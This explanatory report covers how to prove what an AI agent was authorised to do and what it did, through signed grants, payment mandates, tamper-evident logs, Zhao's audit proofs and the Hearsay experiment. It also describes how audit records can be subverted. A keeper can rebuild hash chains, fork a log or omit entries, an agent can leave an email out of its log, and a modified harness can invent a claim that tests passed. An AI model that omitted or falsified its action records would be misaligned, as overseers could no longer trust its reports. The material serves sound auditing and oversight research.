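The manager's permission lasts until the end of the month, but the token lasts only half an hour, and the software gets a new one as needed. The authorization server uses a secret key to compute the signature from the token's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the contents have been altered. Other systems use tokens that the mail service can't interpret, so it looks up what each one permits on the authorization server.

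This is better evidence than a line in the agent's log, because the authorization server received the manager's approval and can keep its own record of it. But the server's record is independent only if the team that runs the agent does not control the server.

A token also has to identify the right parties. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, partly because they do not convey identity. If an agent and three employees share one key, the mail service's log may not show which of them sent the lease. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, stresses that identifying an agent does not establish that it may act for a particular person or task. OAuth also lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf, without a user's approval. Such a token can be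 genuine and valid without being evidence that a person agreed to anything.

Outsiders also cannot look inside the company's systems. According to Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want outsiders to be able to verify who authorised an agent. Their position paper, *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, proposes extending OAuth with credentials that describe the agent and a signed delegation that links it to its user. If the delegation also states the agent's limits, it narrows the gap between apparent and actual authority. The supplier in the earlier example would then have seen the $10,000 limit before accepting the order.

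### When a grant ends

A token can still work after the permission behind it has been withdrawn. Suppose the manager approves the request at 10:00 and the token expires at 10:30. At 10:10 the two sides settle their dispute and the manager withdraws the permission. The agent sends the lease at 10:12. If the mail service checks only the signature and the expiry time, it will send the email. Anyone who examines the token later will find that it was genuine and had not expired, even though the manager had withdrawn the permission two minutes before the agent used it.

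Short-lived tokens limit the damage, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly because they reduce the need for a separate way to cancel them. The mail service can also ask the authorization server about a token before accepting it, but this adds a delay and makes the service depend on that server. Or it can subscribe to notices about withdrawn permissions. The draft requires services to act on these notices "without undue delay", which still allows some delay.

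Kidd's commission against French ships raised a similar difficulty, because news of the peace with France was slow to reach Indian waters. Under the Restatement of Agency, a principal's withdrawal of actual authority takes effect once the agent has notice of it. By that rule, the email at 10:12 might count as authorised if notice of the withdrawal had not yet reached the agent's software. How courts will apply this rule to software is unsettled.

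A copy of the token is therefore not enough to prove that the grant was in force. The records must also show when the manager approved and withdrew the grant, when notice of the withdrawal reached the agent and the mail service, and when the email went out. These systems' clocks have to agree closely enough to put the events in order. The draft's minimum list of audit fields helps because it includes the time of each event and any withdrawal and its cause.

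### When agents pass permission on

Agents often hand part of a job to other agents. The lease agent might ask a document agent to find the signed lease in the company's archive, which requires access to one folder. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-formed system, authority narrows, or at least never widens, as one party passes it to the next.

Without that limit, the company risks what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own access to do something the original requester had no right to do. For example, the document agent may have access to the whole archive, including personnel files that the lease agent has no right to see. If the document agent checks only its own permissions, the lease agent can obtain a personnel file by asking for it.

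Handing over a copy of the original token makes matters worse, because anyone who obtains the copy may be able to use it for other things. Kasselman and colleagues consider it bad practice for a tool to forward an agent's token to another service, and recommend exchanging the token for a new one. The OAuth standard for such exchanges, published in 2020, allows the new token to list everyone who acted earlier in the chain. This list is for information only, and services must base their decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor. The list can help an investigator reconstruct events, but it does not show that anyone checked each step.

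A chain of grants is harder to verify when it crosses company boundaries. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing mechanisms were designed for a single organisation and a few hand-offs, and do not adequately express or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly between companies. An investigator may have to collect a grant from every company involved and check that none had lapsed. One missing grant can leave every later one unproved, since an agent cannot pass on authority it never had.

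### Permission to send this file to this address

The token in the table allows the agent to "send email", which is much broader than what the manager permitted. If the agent sent the lease to the wrong lawyer, the company could produce a token with a valid signature, but that would prove only that the agent was allowed to send email.

The details of a tool call, such as an email's recipient, text and attached file, are called its arguments. A grant bound to a call's arguments fixes some or all of them in advance. In Zhao's example, a policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and contain a hash of the attached file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. The company's mail gateway, which handles every outgoing message,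 can then compute the hash of the file it delivers and compare it with the one in the grant.

The technology for this largely exists. A 2023 extension to OAuth lets software request permission with structured details, such as a payee and an amount, instead of a broad label. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens for requests that pass through several parts of a service. Each token is bound to one transaction, so a thief could not reuse it with a larger amount.

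Zhao proves that less specific records cannot establish that a person approved each act with its details. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, a person approved every email together with its recipient and attachment. In the second, nobody gave that approval for one of the emails. If the independent records contain no such approval, or leave out the recipient, they can be identical in both histories. The agent's own log can be identical too, because the agent and its operators write it. Anyone applying a fixed rule to identical records must reach the same verdict both times. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, so a sound rule cannot return that verdict in either.

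The IETF draft does not yet solve this problem. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A company could fill in every required field and still be unable to show that the agent used the address the manager had approved.

A grant restricts only the arguments it specifies. If it fixes the recipient and the attachment but not the text of the message, the agent could send the right file to the right lawyer and include a confidential figure from another case. The company has to decide in advance which details could do harm and specify those in the grant.

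### Why a click in the agent's window is not enough

Many agents ask the user to confirm an action first, with a question such as "Send this email?" and a button. Under draft-ietf-wimse-aims, as Zhao quotes it, a click of this kind does not amount to authorization on its own. It counts only when it is tied to a grant that the authorization server has issued. The July text by Kasselman and colleagues contained the same rule and suggested a way to satisfy it, in which the agent's software asks the authorization server for approval, the server sends a notification to the manager's phone, and the manager approves or refuses there.

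The extra step matters because the agent's own software displays the question, receives the click and writes the log entry. If that software is faulty or an attacker controls it, it might show the manager one address and send the email to another, or log a click that nobody made. When the request goes through the authorization server, a separate system records what the manager approved.

This rule concerns what a service should accept as permission, not what the manager wanted. A manager who clicks "yes" has told the agent to go ahead, and in agency law that may be enough for actual authority. The company could then have authorised the email but have no independent record to prove it. Zhao notes that a missing grant does not show that the user did not intend to send the message.

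The phone method is also incomplete. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task, and that it may need further design work.

### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a working design for grants of this kind. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for sign-in standards. AP2 calls its signed permissions "mandates." A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

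AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The agent repeats back what it expects to buy. The user then approves the conditions on what AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls a trusted surface, a screen run by conventional software with no AI model. This produces two open mandates, which state the conditions but not a particular order. They include the agent's public key, so that another agent cannot use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.

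When the price falls, the merchant signs a description of the order. The agent then uses its own key to sign closed mandates, which contain a hash of that description and so apply only to this order. The merchant checks the signatures and compares the order with the user's conditions, and the company that supplies the payment details makes the same checks for the payment. Signed receipts record whether the merchant and the payment processor accepted or refused. If the user is present when the order is ready, they can approve it directly and no open mandates are needed.

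The signatures also protect the parties from each other. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, which fits AP2 into a wider shopping protocol, the shopping platform signs the merchant's signature along with the order, so neither side can replace the terms unnoticed. In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes and checks that the mandates and receipts match. Under AP2, the result counts as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

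The strength of that evidence depends on who signed. AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles, so the agent's maker may also run the screen where the user gives approval. It also accepts signatures from trusted agent providers in place of the user's own. A mandate signed that way proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval.

An agent could also try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was refused, but it also treats the agent as a potential attacker, which might ignore that rule. A merchant sees only its own sale, so the payment companies are better placed to notice a second use. The specification also sets no period for keeping the mandates and no procedure for investigators to retrieve them, so a mandate could be unavailable when it is needed, as Kidd's papers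 were.

### One approval for many acts

A drawback of detailed grants is that a manager who has to approve forty emails a day will probably stop reading them, and the company will then have good records of approvals that meant very little. Zhao accepts that approving each act separately may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestions without checking them. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of this tendency, but a log of their clicks cannot show whether they were aware of it.

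Zhao proposes letting one grant cover a defined batch. The manager could approve emailing four files to one lawyer until Friday, in a grant that lists each file's hash. The mail gateway could check every email against that list, and the agent would need new approval for a fifth file or a different address. The record would be as precise as four separate approvals, but the manager would make only one decision.

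Zhao offers no measurements of whether people read batch requests more carefully, and a list of forty files may get no more attention than forty buttons. An agent with batch approval can also do more harm before anyone looks again, so batches suit routine work better than payments or confidential documents. The limits of the batch have to be exact. Permission to send "anything the lawyer needs" would save the manager as many clicks, but nobody could check an email against it without first deciding what the lawyer needed.

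## How tamper-evident logs reveal later changes

Suppose the company in the lease dispute hands over its agent's log, and an entry names the permitted lawyer as the recipient of the lease. The other side suspects somebody changed the name after the dispute began. In an ordinary text file, such an edit may leave no trace. Engineers can attach short computed values to the entries so that an edit produces a mismatch. A reader can then test the log's integrity, meaning that the entries supplied have not changed since the log's keeper finalized them.

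### A chain of three entries

The values are hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that can tie a grant to one attached file. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown input from its hash except by guessing.

To link the entries, the keeper hashes each one together with the hash before it. If H is the hash function and eᵢ is the entry at position i, then

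hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where h₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a string of zeros. In the example below, the manager had permitted emails only to a lawyer named Adams, and the agent sent the lease to Baker by mistake.

| Entry | Content | Hash stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 14:02, fetched the signed lease | h₁ = H(h₀, e₁) |
| e₂ | 14:05, emailed the lease to Baker | h₂ = H(h₁, e₂) |
| e₃ | 14:09, emailed Adams about the notice period | h₃ = H(h₂, e₃) |

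Someone now changes "Baker" to "Adams" in the second entry. A reader checks the log by recomputing every hash. The first hash matches, but the second does not, because hashing h₁ with the altered entry gives h₂′ instead of the stored h₂. The editor could hide this mismatch by replacing h₂ with h₂′, but then the third hash would not match, because the keeper computed h₃ from the original h₂.

If the editor replaces h₃ as well, every check passes. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. Removing entries from the end is even easier. If the editor deletes the third entry and its hash, the first two still form a valid chain.

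Both tricks can be exposed by a checkpoint, a short signed summary of the log at one moment, held by someone other than the log's keeper. If the company had sent the other side's lawyer a checkpoint at 15:00 showing three entries and a final hash of h₃, the lawyer could detect a rebuilt chain by its different final hash and a shortened one by its missing entries. The hash h₃ alone fixes all three entries and their order, because it depends on h₂, which depends on h₁.

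Entries made after a checkpoint have no protection until the next one. If the agent sends an email at 15:01 and the next checkpoint is at 16:00, the keeper has 59 minutes to rewrite the entry undetected.

### Signatures and keys that change over time

The keeper signs a checkpoint the way an authorization server signs an access token, and so cannot later deny issuing it. Keepers can also sign individual entries, which stops an intruder who can write to the file but lacks the secret key from forging entries. But the keeper can still alter an entry, rebuild the chain and sign it again. An attacker who takes over the logging machine may find the key there and do the same.

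In 1997 the computer scientists Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a property called forward integrity, under which a break-in today does not let the attacker rewrite yesterday's entries undetected. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to achieve it. An earlier version of their paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps:

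1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a secret starting key, A₀.
2. For each entry, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses its current key to compute an authentication code for the new chain value. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
3. The logging machine hashes the current key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and permanently erases the old key.

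An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Hashing is irreversible, so the attacker cannot recover the earlier keys or forge codes for the first 500 entries. They can still delete those entries, but the trusted machine knows A₀ and can compute every later key, so it will notice the loss the next time the two machines communicate. An attacker who breaks in just before the machine erases the key for entry 500 can forge that entry too.

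Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker controls the machine, it writes whatever the attacker wants, and that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. Preventing deletion requires a medium nobody can overwrite, such as paper, and they mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to the trusted machine does not need the scheme, because it can send each entry there as soon as it writes it. An agent that works through online services will often have such a connection.

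Whoever runs the trusted machine can compute every key and therefore every authentication code, which is a more serious weakness in a dispute about an agent's authority. If the company runs both machines, it can produce a false log with valid codes. The scheme helps an honest log keeper detect changes made by a later intruder, but outsiders can't use it to detect a log that the keeper falsified.

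### Proving one entry without handing over the whole log

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's keeper may be dishonest from the beginning. In its design, outside auditors repeatedly ask the keeper to prove that a particular entry is in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it.

A hash chain can provide both proofs, but inefficiently. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, the keeper has to supply data for every entry in between. Crosby and Wallach put this at up to 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries, whereas their prototype needed a proof of 3 kilobytes.

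The saving comes from arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. The keeper first hashes each record, giving a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄, and then hashes these in pairs:

- b₁ = H(a₁, a₂)
- b₂ = H(a₃, a₄)
- r₄ = H(b₁, b₂)

The value at the top, r₄, is the root. Changing any record changes the root, so a checkpoint needs to contain only the root and the number of entries.

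To prove that the third record is in the log, the keeper supplies the record, a₄ and b₁. The reader hashes the record to get a₃, combines a₃ with a₄ to get b₂, combines b₁ with b₂, and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. This is called an inclusion proof. The reader never sees the other three records, which helps if they concern other clients.

Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

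A consistency proof connects two checkpoints. Suppose an auditor holds r₄ and the log then grows to six entries. The keeper hashes the two new records and combines the hashes into b₃, so the new root is r₆ = H(r₄, b₃). To show that the first four entries are unchanged, the keeper sends b₃, and the auditor checks that H(r₄, b₃) equals r₆. If the keeper had altered the second entry after the auditor received r₄, the new root would be computed from a different left half, and the keeper could not find a value of b₃ that made the auditor's result match it.

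Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses these proofs. Browsers use the certificates to check that they have reached the genuine site, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. According to *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp. Anyone holding that timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log's operator cannot provide one, the failure is evidence against the operator. Under the paper's limit, a consistency proof for a million entries contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

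### Different logs for different people

A dishonest keeper can pass all these checks by maintaining two logs, which engineers call equivocation or a fork. Suppose the lease company gives the other side a version in which the lease went to Adams, and gives its insurer a version in which the lease went to Baker, so that it can claim for the mistake. Each party receives signed checkpoints from its own version, and its inclusion and consistency proofs continue to succeed as that log grows.

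Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs alone do not prevent this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms do.

The two parties can expose the deception by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, at least one is false, and the signatures show that the keeper issued both. If they cover different numbers of entries, the parties can demand a consistency proof linking the two checkpoints, which the keeper cannot produce.

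An outside party called a witness collects a log's checkpoints and checks that they agree. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever submits an entry immediately passes the resulting checkpoint to auditors, who exchange checkpoints with one another. Alternatively, the keeper can publish the checkpoints where all the auditors will see the same ones. Auditors can detect a change only if at least one of them is honest and some auditor examines every checkpoint.

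Schneier and Kelsey suggested that two logging machines could exchange their current hashes and each record the other's hash in its own log. If a keeper later rewrites entries made before the exchange, that log will no longer match the hash stored in the other. This works best when different organisations run the machines, since a single owner could rewrite both logs.

### Trusted timestamps

A checkpoint fixes the order of entries, but their timestamps come from the keeper's own clock. A timestamping authority can supply a more reliable time. The keeper sends it a hash of the data, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. The authority never sees the data, so the keeper can timestamp confidential records.

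The token proves that the data existed by the stated time, which helps a reader tell permission given in advance from later ratification. If the manager's permission has a token from 14:00 and the independent mail service sent the email at 14:05, the permission must have existed before the email was sent. If the token were from the next morning, the permission could have been written before or after the email.

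A timestamp shows only that data existed by a certain time, and the data may be much older. The keeper can narrow the range by entering each timestamp token in the log. Later hashes then depend on a signature the keeper could not have predicted, so the keeper must have chained the entries that follow after receiving the token. A second token, issued for the next checkpoint, shows that the keeper chained those entries between the two times. The events described in the entries may still have happened earlier or not happened at all.

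### Agent Flight Recorder

These techniques are old, and researchers have recently begun combining them in logs designed for AI agents. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and measured one such system, a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. It records each action in eight parts:

- what the AI model proposed to do
- which safety rules the software checked, and the result
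- whether a person approved the action
- what the software actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which documents and environment the agent was using
- which versions of the software were running
- which other agent, if any, had requested the action

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some AI companies' contracts may forbid logging it.

The system links the records in a hash chain and groups them into batches called epochs, which contained 100 records each in the main tests. At the end of each epoch, the system builds a Merkle tree and hashes its root with the previous epoch's result, so a missing epoch breaks the sequence. It then sends the resulting 32-byte value to a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers.

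The full contents of each action stay off the ledger and can be encrypted separately, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three actions out of a thousand without revealing the rest. This works only while the company controls who gets the keys, because anyone who obtains the key for an epoch, for instance through a subpoena, can read everything in it.

The measured overhead was small. On simulated workloads of 10,000 actions, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The protection and the more detailed records together therefore added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the abstract describes the full system's totals as additions. Around one action in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the software had to finish an epoch and sign a ledger transaction, but that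 is still short compared with many agent actions. A replay of 38 actions from real coding agents showed a similar pattern.

Ledger fees depend mainly on the network and epoch size. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 100 transactions on a test network and estimated that recording 100,000 actions in epochs of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one action per second, an attacker would have at most about 100 seconds to change an entry before its epoch reached the ledger. Epochs of ten would cut this to ten seconds and raise the cheaper network's fee to $22.95. The dollar estimates assume particular fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's currency.

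The tampering tests consisted of attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 simulated actions. The table gives the share of attacks that each level of protection caught.

| Protection | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Reordered entries | Forked log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and public ledger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

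The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. In the other tests in that row, the simulated attackers cannot have rebuilt the chain after their changes, since a rebuilt chain would have passed. A determined keeper could rebuild the trees too. The high detection rates without the ledger therefore apply to careless tampering, or to an attacker who can reach only part of the log. The fork tests are closer to the case of a dishonest keeper, and in those tests only a copy of the root outside the log made any difference.

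### Draft formats for agent logs

Several people have proposed common formats for such logs through the IETF, the standards body that also published the OAuth draft. Most of these proposals are individual drafts, which are not standards. *The IETF is not the ‘standards police’* (2021), from APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, explains that a draft does not "even represent a consensus view in the IETF". Each version expires within six months. A company that advertises an "IETF format" for its agent's log may therefore be using a format that only one person has proposed.

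There are many proposals for recording what agents do, and Sahu (2026) cites at least seven other drafts in *Agent Action Receipts*. In May 2026 the engineer Mirja Kühlewind requested an IETF session to form a working group on the subject. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) wanted records that could connect a user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions in force and the resulting actions across different services. The request was declined on 6 July, according to its history.

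*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) gives one of the more detailed formats. The latest version, from August 2026, requires every record to contain the hash of the previous one. It also specifies exactly how to write out each record before hashing, because two programs that ordered the same fields differently would otherwise get different hashes. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. When a session ends, the software computes a hash covering the earlier records, and the draft recommends storing that hash in a separate system. Because this is only a recommendation, a company could follow every mandatory rule and still be able to rebuild the whole log.

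Processing time and storage are unlikely to be the reasons for leaving these protections out. The March version of Sharif's draft estimated that signing and hashing would take about two milliseconds per record, and that an agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes in a year.

Under Sharif's rules for deleting personal data, the keeper replaces a deleted record with a marker, called a tombstone. The tombstone contains the original record's hash, so checking software can accept the break in the chain. A reader can see that a record was deleted, but nothing in the chain protects the tombstone's own text, including the stated reason for the deletion. A keeper could remove an embarrassing email and cite privacy law. Under Crosby and Wallach's stricter approach, the parties agree beforehand which kinds of entries may be deleted, and the keeper proves that no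 others have been.

To know which changes a log can reveal, a reader has to know exactly what each hash covers. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), another draft format, whose March version has since expired, states that a change to any field in a record will be detectable. But its formula hashes only seven fields, including the time, the tool's name and the action's cost, and omits the action's inputs and outputs. In the lease log, someone could therefore change the recipient from Baker to Adams and every hash would still match, even when checked against a checkpoint held by the other side. The signature would not reveal the change either, because it covers only those hashes.

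Stone's format also packages the log with the public key and a small program for checking it. Stone acknowledges that nothing in the package proves whose key it is. A dishonest keeper could also supply a program that always reports success. A careful investigator would therefore get the key from another source and check the log with independent software.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) comes closest to requiring an outside witness. The agent's operator signs the records, and an independent "Evidence Custodian" registers them under rules that include checks on the hash chain and the order of events. That version of the profile expired in October 2026.

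### What a public ledger adds to an ordinary witness

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public ledger suits companies that had not agreed on a neutral witness before their dispute began. A timestamping authority or a shared log works only if both sides trust whoever runs it. Anyone can read the same roots on a public ledger, and the roots remain available if the agent's operator goes out of business.

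This is an advantage, but a ledger accepts roots from anyone, so a reader needs to know in advance which account belongs to the recorder. In the Flight Recorder design, the operator publishes that information separately. An operator that had not committed to one account could run two recorders and later point to the more convenient one. Operators can also delay sending roots, which leaves entries unprotected for longer unless somebody is watching for gaps.

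The ledger does not store the entries. If the company loses them, the root still proves that a log existed, but the entries cannot be recovered from it. Even if Kidd had been able to lodge a hash of his journal in London, it could not have replaced the journal. The parties need a separate arrangement for keeping and disclosing the records.

The software caught each fork by comparing the fork's roots with the originals on the ledger. It would have caught the same forks if the other party had kept the originals in its mailbox, so the tests do not show that a ledger works better than other witnesses. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested no alternative to a blockchain, and they accept that a shared log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when two parties have already agreed on an auditor.

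For the lease company, the simplest witness would be the other side's lawyer, who could receive hourly checkpoints by email and would have good reason to keep them. A ledger is more useful for an agent that deals with thousands of strangers, any of whom might later dispute what it did.

### What a successful check establishes

A reader can conclude from a successful check that the entries and their order have not changed since the checkpoint, provided that the hash function is sound, the hashes cover every detail in dispute, and the checkpoint came from outside the keeper's control. The check cannot show that the entries were true or complete when the keeper wrote them.

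## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Kidd's defence depended on a journal he kept himself and on French passes. Officials of the French East India Company had issued the passes before he met the ships, and they had no stake in his trial.

Even if the journal had survived unaltered, the court would have had only Kidd's word that it was complete and true.

An AI agent's log raises the same doubts. Hash chains and checkpoints can help show that the log is unaltered. But it is complete only if every action of the relevant kind has an entry, and its entries are true only if the events happened as described. Financial auditors already test for completeness and truth separately. Zhao notes that an international auditing standard distinguishes completeness, which means the books contain every event, from occurrence, which means the recorded events happened.

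The passes were better evidence than the journal because Kidd did not help write them, but independent documents can also contain mistakes. The pass for the *Quedagh Merchant* names two Armenians as the ship's commanders, while witnesses at the trial said that Wright, an Englishman, commanded it. The French official may have written down what the applicants told him.

### Three possible verdicts

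Zhao's method starts with the wording of the claim, which Zhao calls auditable if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records the auditor needs and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Nobody can check "our agent is safe" against records, because it doesn't specify what would make it false. The parties agree on the four requirements before anyone reads the records, which stops a company from choosing a convenient standard once it knows the results.

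For a claim that every action of some kind followed a policy, there are three verdicts:

- **Supported:** evidence shows that the records capture every relevant action, and each action followed the policy.
- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one relevant action broke the policy. If the breach is the lack of something, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period.
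- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

A finding of "contradicted" needs far less evidence than a finding of "supported" because the claim is about every action. If the lease agent sent a thousand emails, a record of one unapproved email is enough to contradict the claim, even if the other 999 records have disappeared. To support the claim, the company needs evidence that all thousand were approved and that the agent sent no others.

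### Why identical records must produce the same verdict

Zhao turns this reasoning into a proof, using a simple model of who writes what. In the model, the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway or an authorization server run by other teams, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. The model also assumes that any approval they record from a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

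An auditor applies a rule to the records to reach a verdict. Zhao calls the rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the lease agent's log for March contains two emails to Adams, the permitted lawyer, both covered by grants. The agent may have sent only those two emails, or it may also have emailed the lease to a newspaper and left that email out of the log. The log would be the same in both cases, but the claim that every email had a grant would be true only in the first.

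The log is the same whether or not the agent emailed the newspaper, so a fixed rule must return the same verdict in both cases, as in the earlier argument about unrecorded approvals. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent had sent the email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it had not, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable". This is Zhao's central lemma.

Let A be the set of actions the agent took and L the set of actions in its log. The model rules out invented entries, so L is a subset of A. An auditor who checks every entry learns that every action in L had a grant, but the claim is about every action in A. The set A \ L contains the actions the agent took but did not log, and nothing in L limits how many there are.

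Zhao draws two conclusions about completeness from the lemma. First, if the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no sound rule can return "supported". Second, signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not help if they cover only the entries that the audited party chose to submit. For example, the lease company could send hourly checkpoints to the other side's lawyer for a year, and every one would match the log even though the log had never contained the email to the newspaper.

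Zhao also proves that one exception is enough for "contradicted". If the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete grant log contains no grant covering it, the claim is false in every history that fits those records.

Assuming that the audited party never invents entries strengthens the negative results, because even a party this honest cannot support its claim with its own log. But the proof about a single exception can depend on the agent's own entry to show that the agent acted. If a software fault or an intruder wrote that entry, the verdict "contradicted" could be wrong.

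### An emailing agent in five states of evidence

Zhao applies the method to an invented law firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao wrote the records as a teaching example and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the reasoning but does not measure how well it works.

The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao replaces this with the narrower claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of the firm's policy. Version 3, described earlier, requires a person to approve a grant tied to the recipient and the attached file. Three systems write the evidence. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server records grants, and the mail gateway records deliveries.

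In state A, the auditor has only the agent's settings. They let the agent email any domain, and they include an approval step. The settings show what the agent could do, but not what it sent, so the auditor can't tell whether the claim is true.

State B adds an email of 4 March on which all three logs agree. The authorization server recorded a user's approval at 10:02:11. Four seconds later, the gateway recorded delivery to the approved recipient and a matching hash, which it had computed itself. This email met the policy, but establishing the claim about March still requires a similar match for every other delivery.

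In State C, the agent emailed a file to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but no reference to a grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's complete log contains no grant that covers it, so this one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.

In state D, the agent's log again records no grant for an email, and it also lacks the identifier that links the email across the three systems. The firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log might have contained a grant, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping rather than the email as a breach of the policy.

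State E most closely illustrates the problem with tamper-evident logs. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check, but it lists three emails with attachments, while the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log did not cover, the software may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The server has no grant matching the fourth email, but the case cannot be decided until another record, such as one identifying the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

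Under these rules, a firm can do better by logging less, unless missing entries count against the party that should have written them, which is a question about the burden of proof. States C and E both contain an email sent without a grant. The firm's claim fails in state C, where the agent's own log shows that the agent sent the email, but the firm gets the milder verdict in state E, where the log omits it. Giving the agent an email account that nobody else can use would remove much of this advantage, because the gateway's record would then be evidence that the agent sent the email.

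Zhao did not test the method but suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records, re-signing the shortened log and counting how many verdicts are wrong.

### A log that was false from the start

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with working agents. They studied the harness, the software that calls tools for the AI model and also writes the record of the run. They first audited sixteen agent frameworks with public source code. None of the harnesses kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three wrote an append-only log, and the other thirteen kept nothing comparable. An AI model scored the frameworks from their code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen scores. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

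For the main experiment, they added a hash chain to the records of aider, an open-source coding assistant, and changed the software so that it wrote false records as it ran. In fourteen runs it left out the model's reply. In fourteen others it added a closing statement, which the model had never made, that the agent had rerun the tests and they had all passed.

The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. It was almost certain to, because the harness computed the hashes from entries that were already false.

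Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. They found all fourteen omissions by searching for messages in the ledger that were missing from the harness's record, and all fourteen invented statements by searching for text in the record that had no counterpart in the ledger. Neither search flagged any of 28 honest aider records.

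Careful reading did not reliably expose false or incomplete records. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 only what had happened in each run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report all fourteen times. When they asked it directly whether each record was faithful, it flagged all fourteen records with inventions, seven of the fourteen with a missing reply, and five of thirteen honest ones. It could therefore barely distinguish an omission from an honest record. An omission is harder to spot than an invention because it leaves no sentence that might look suspicious.

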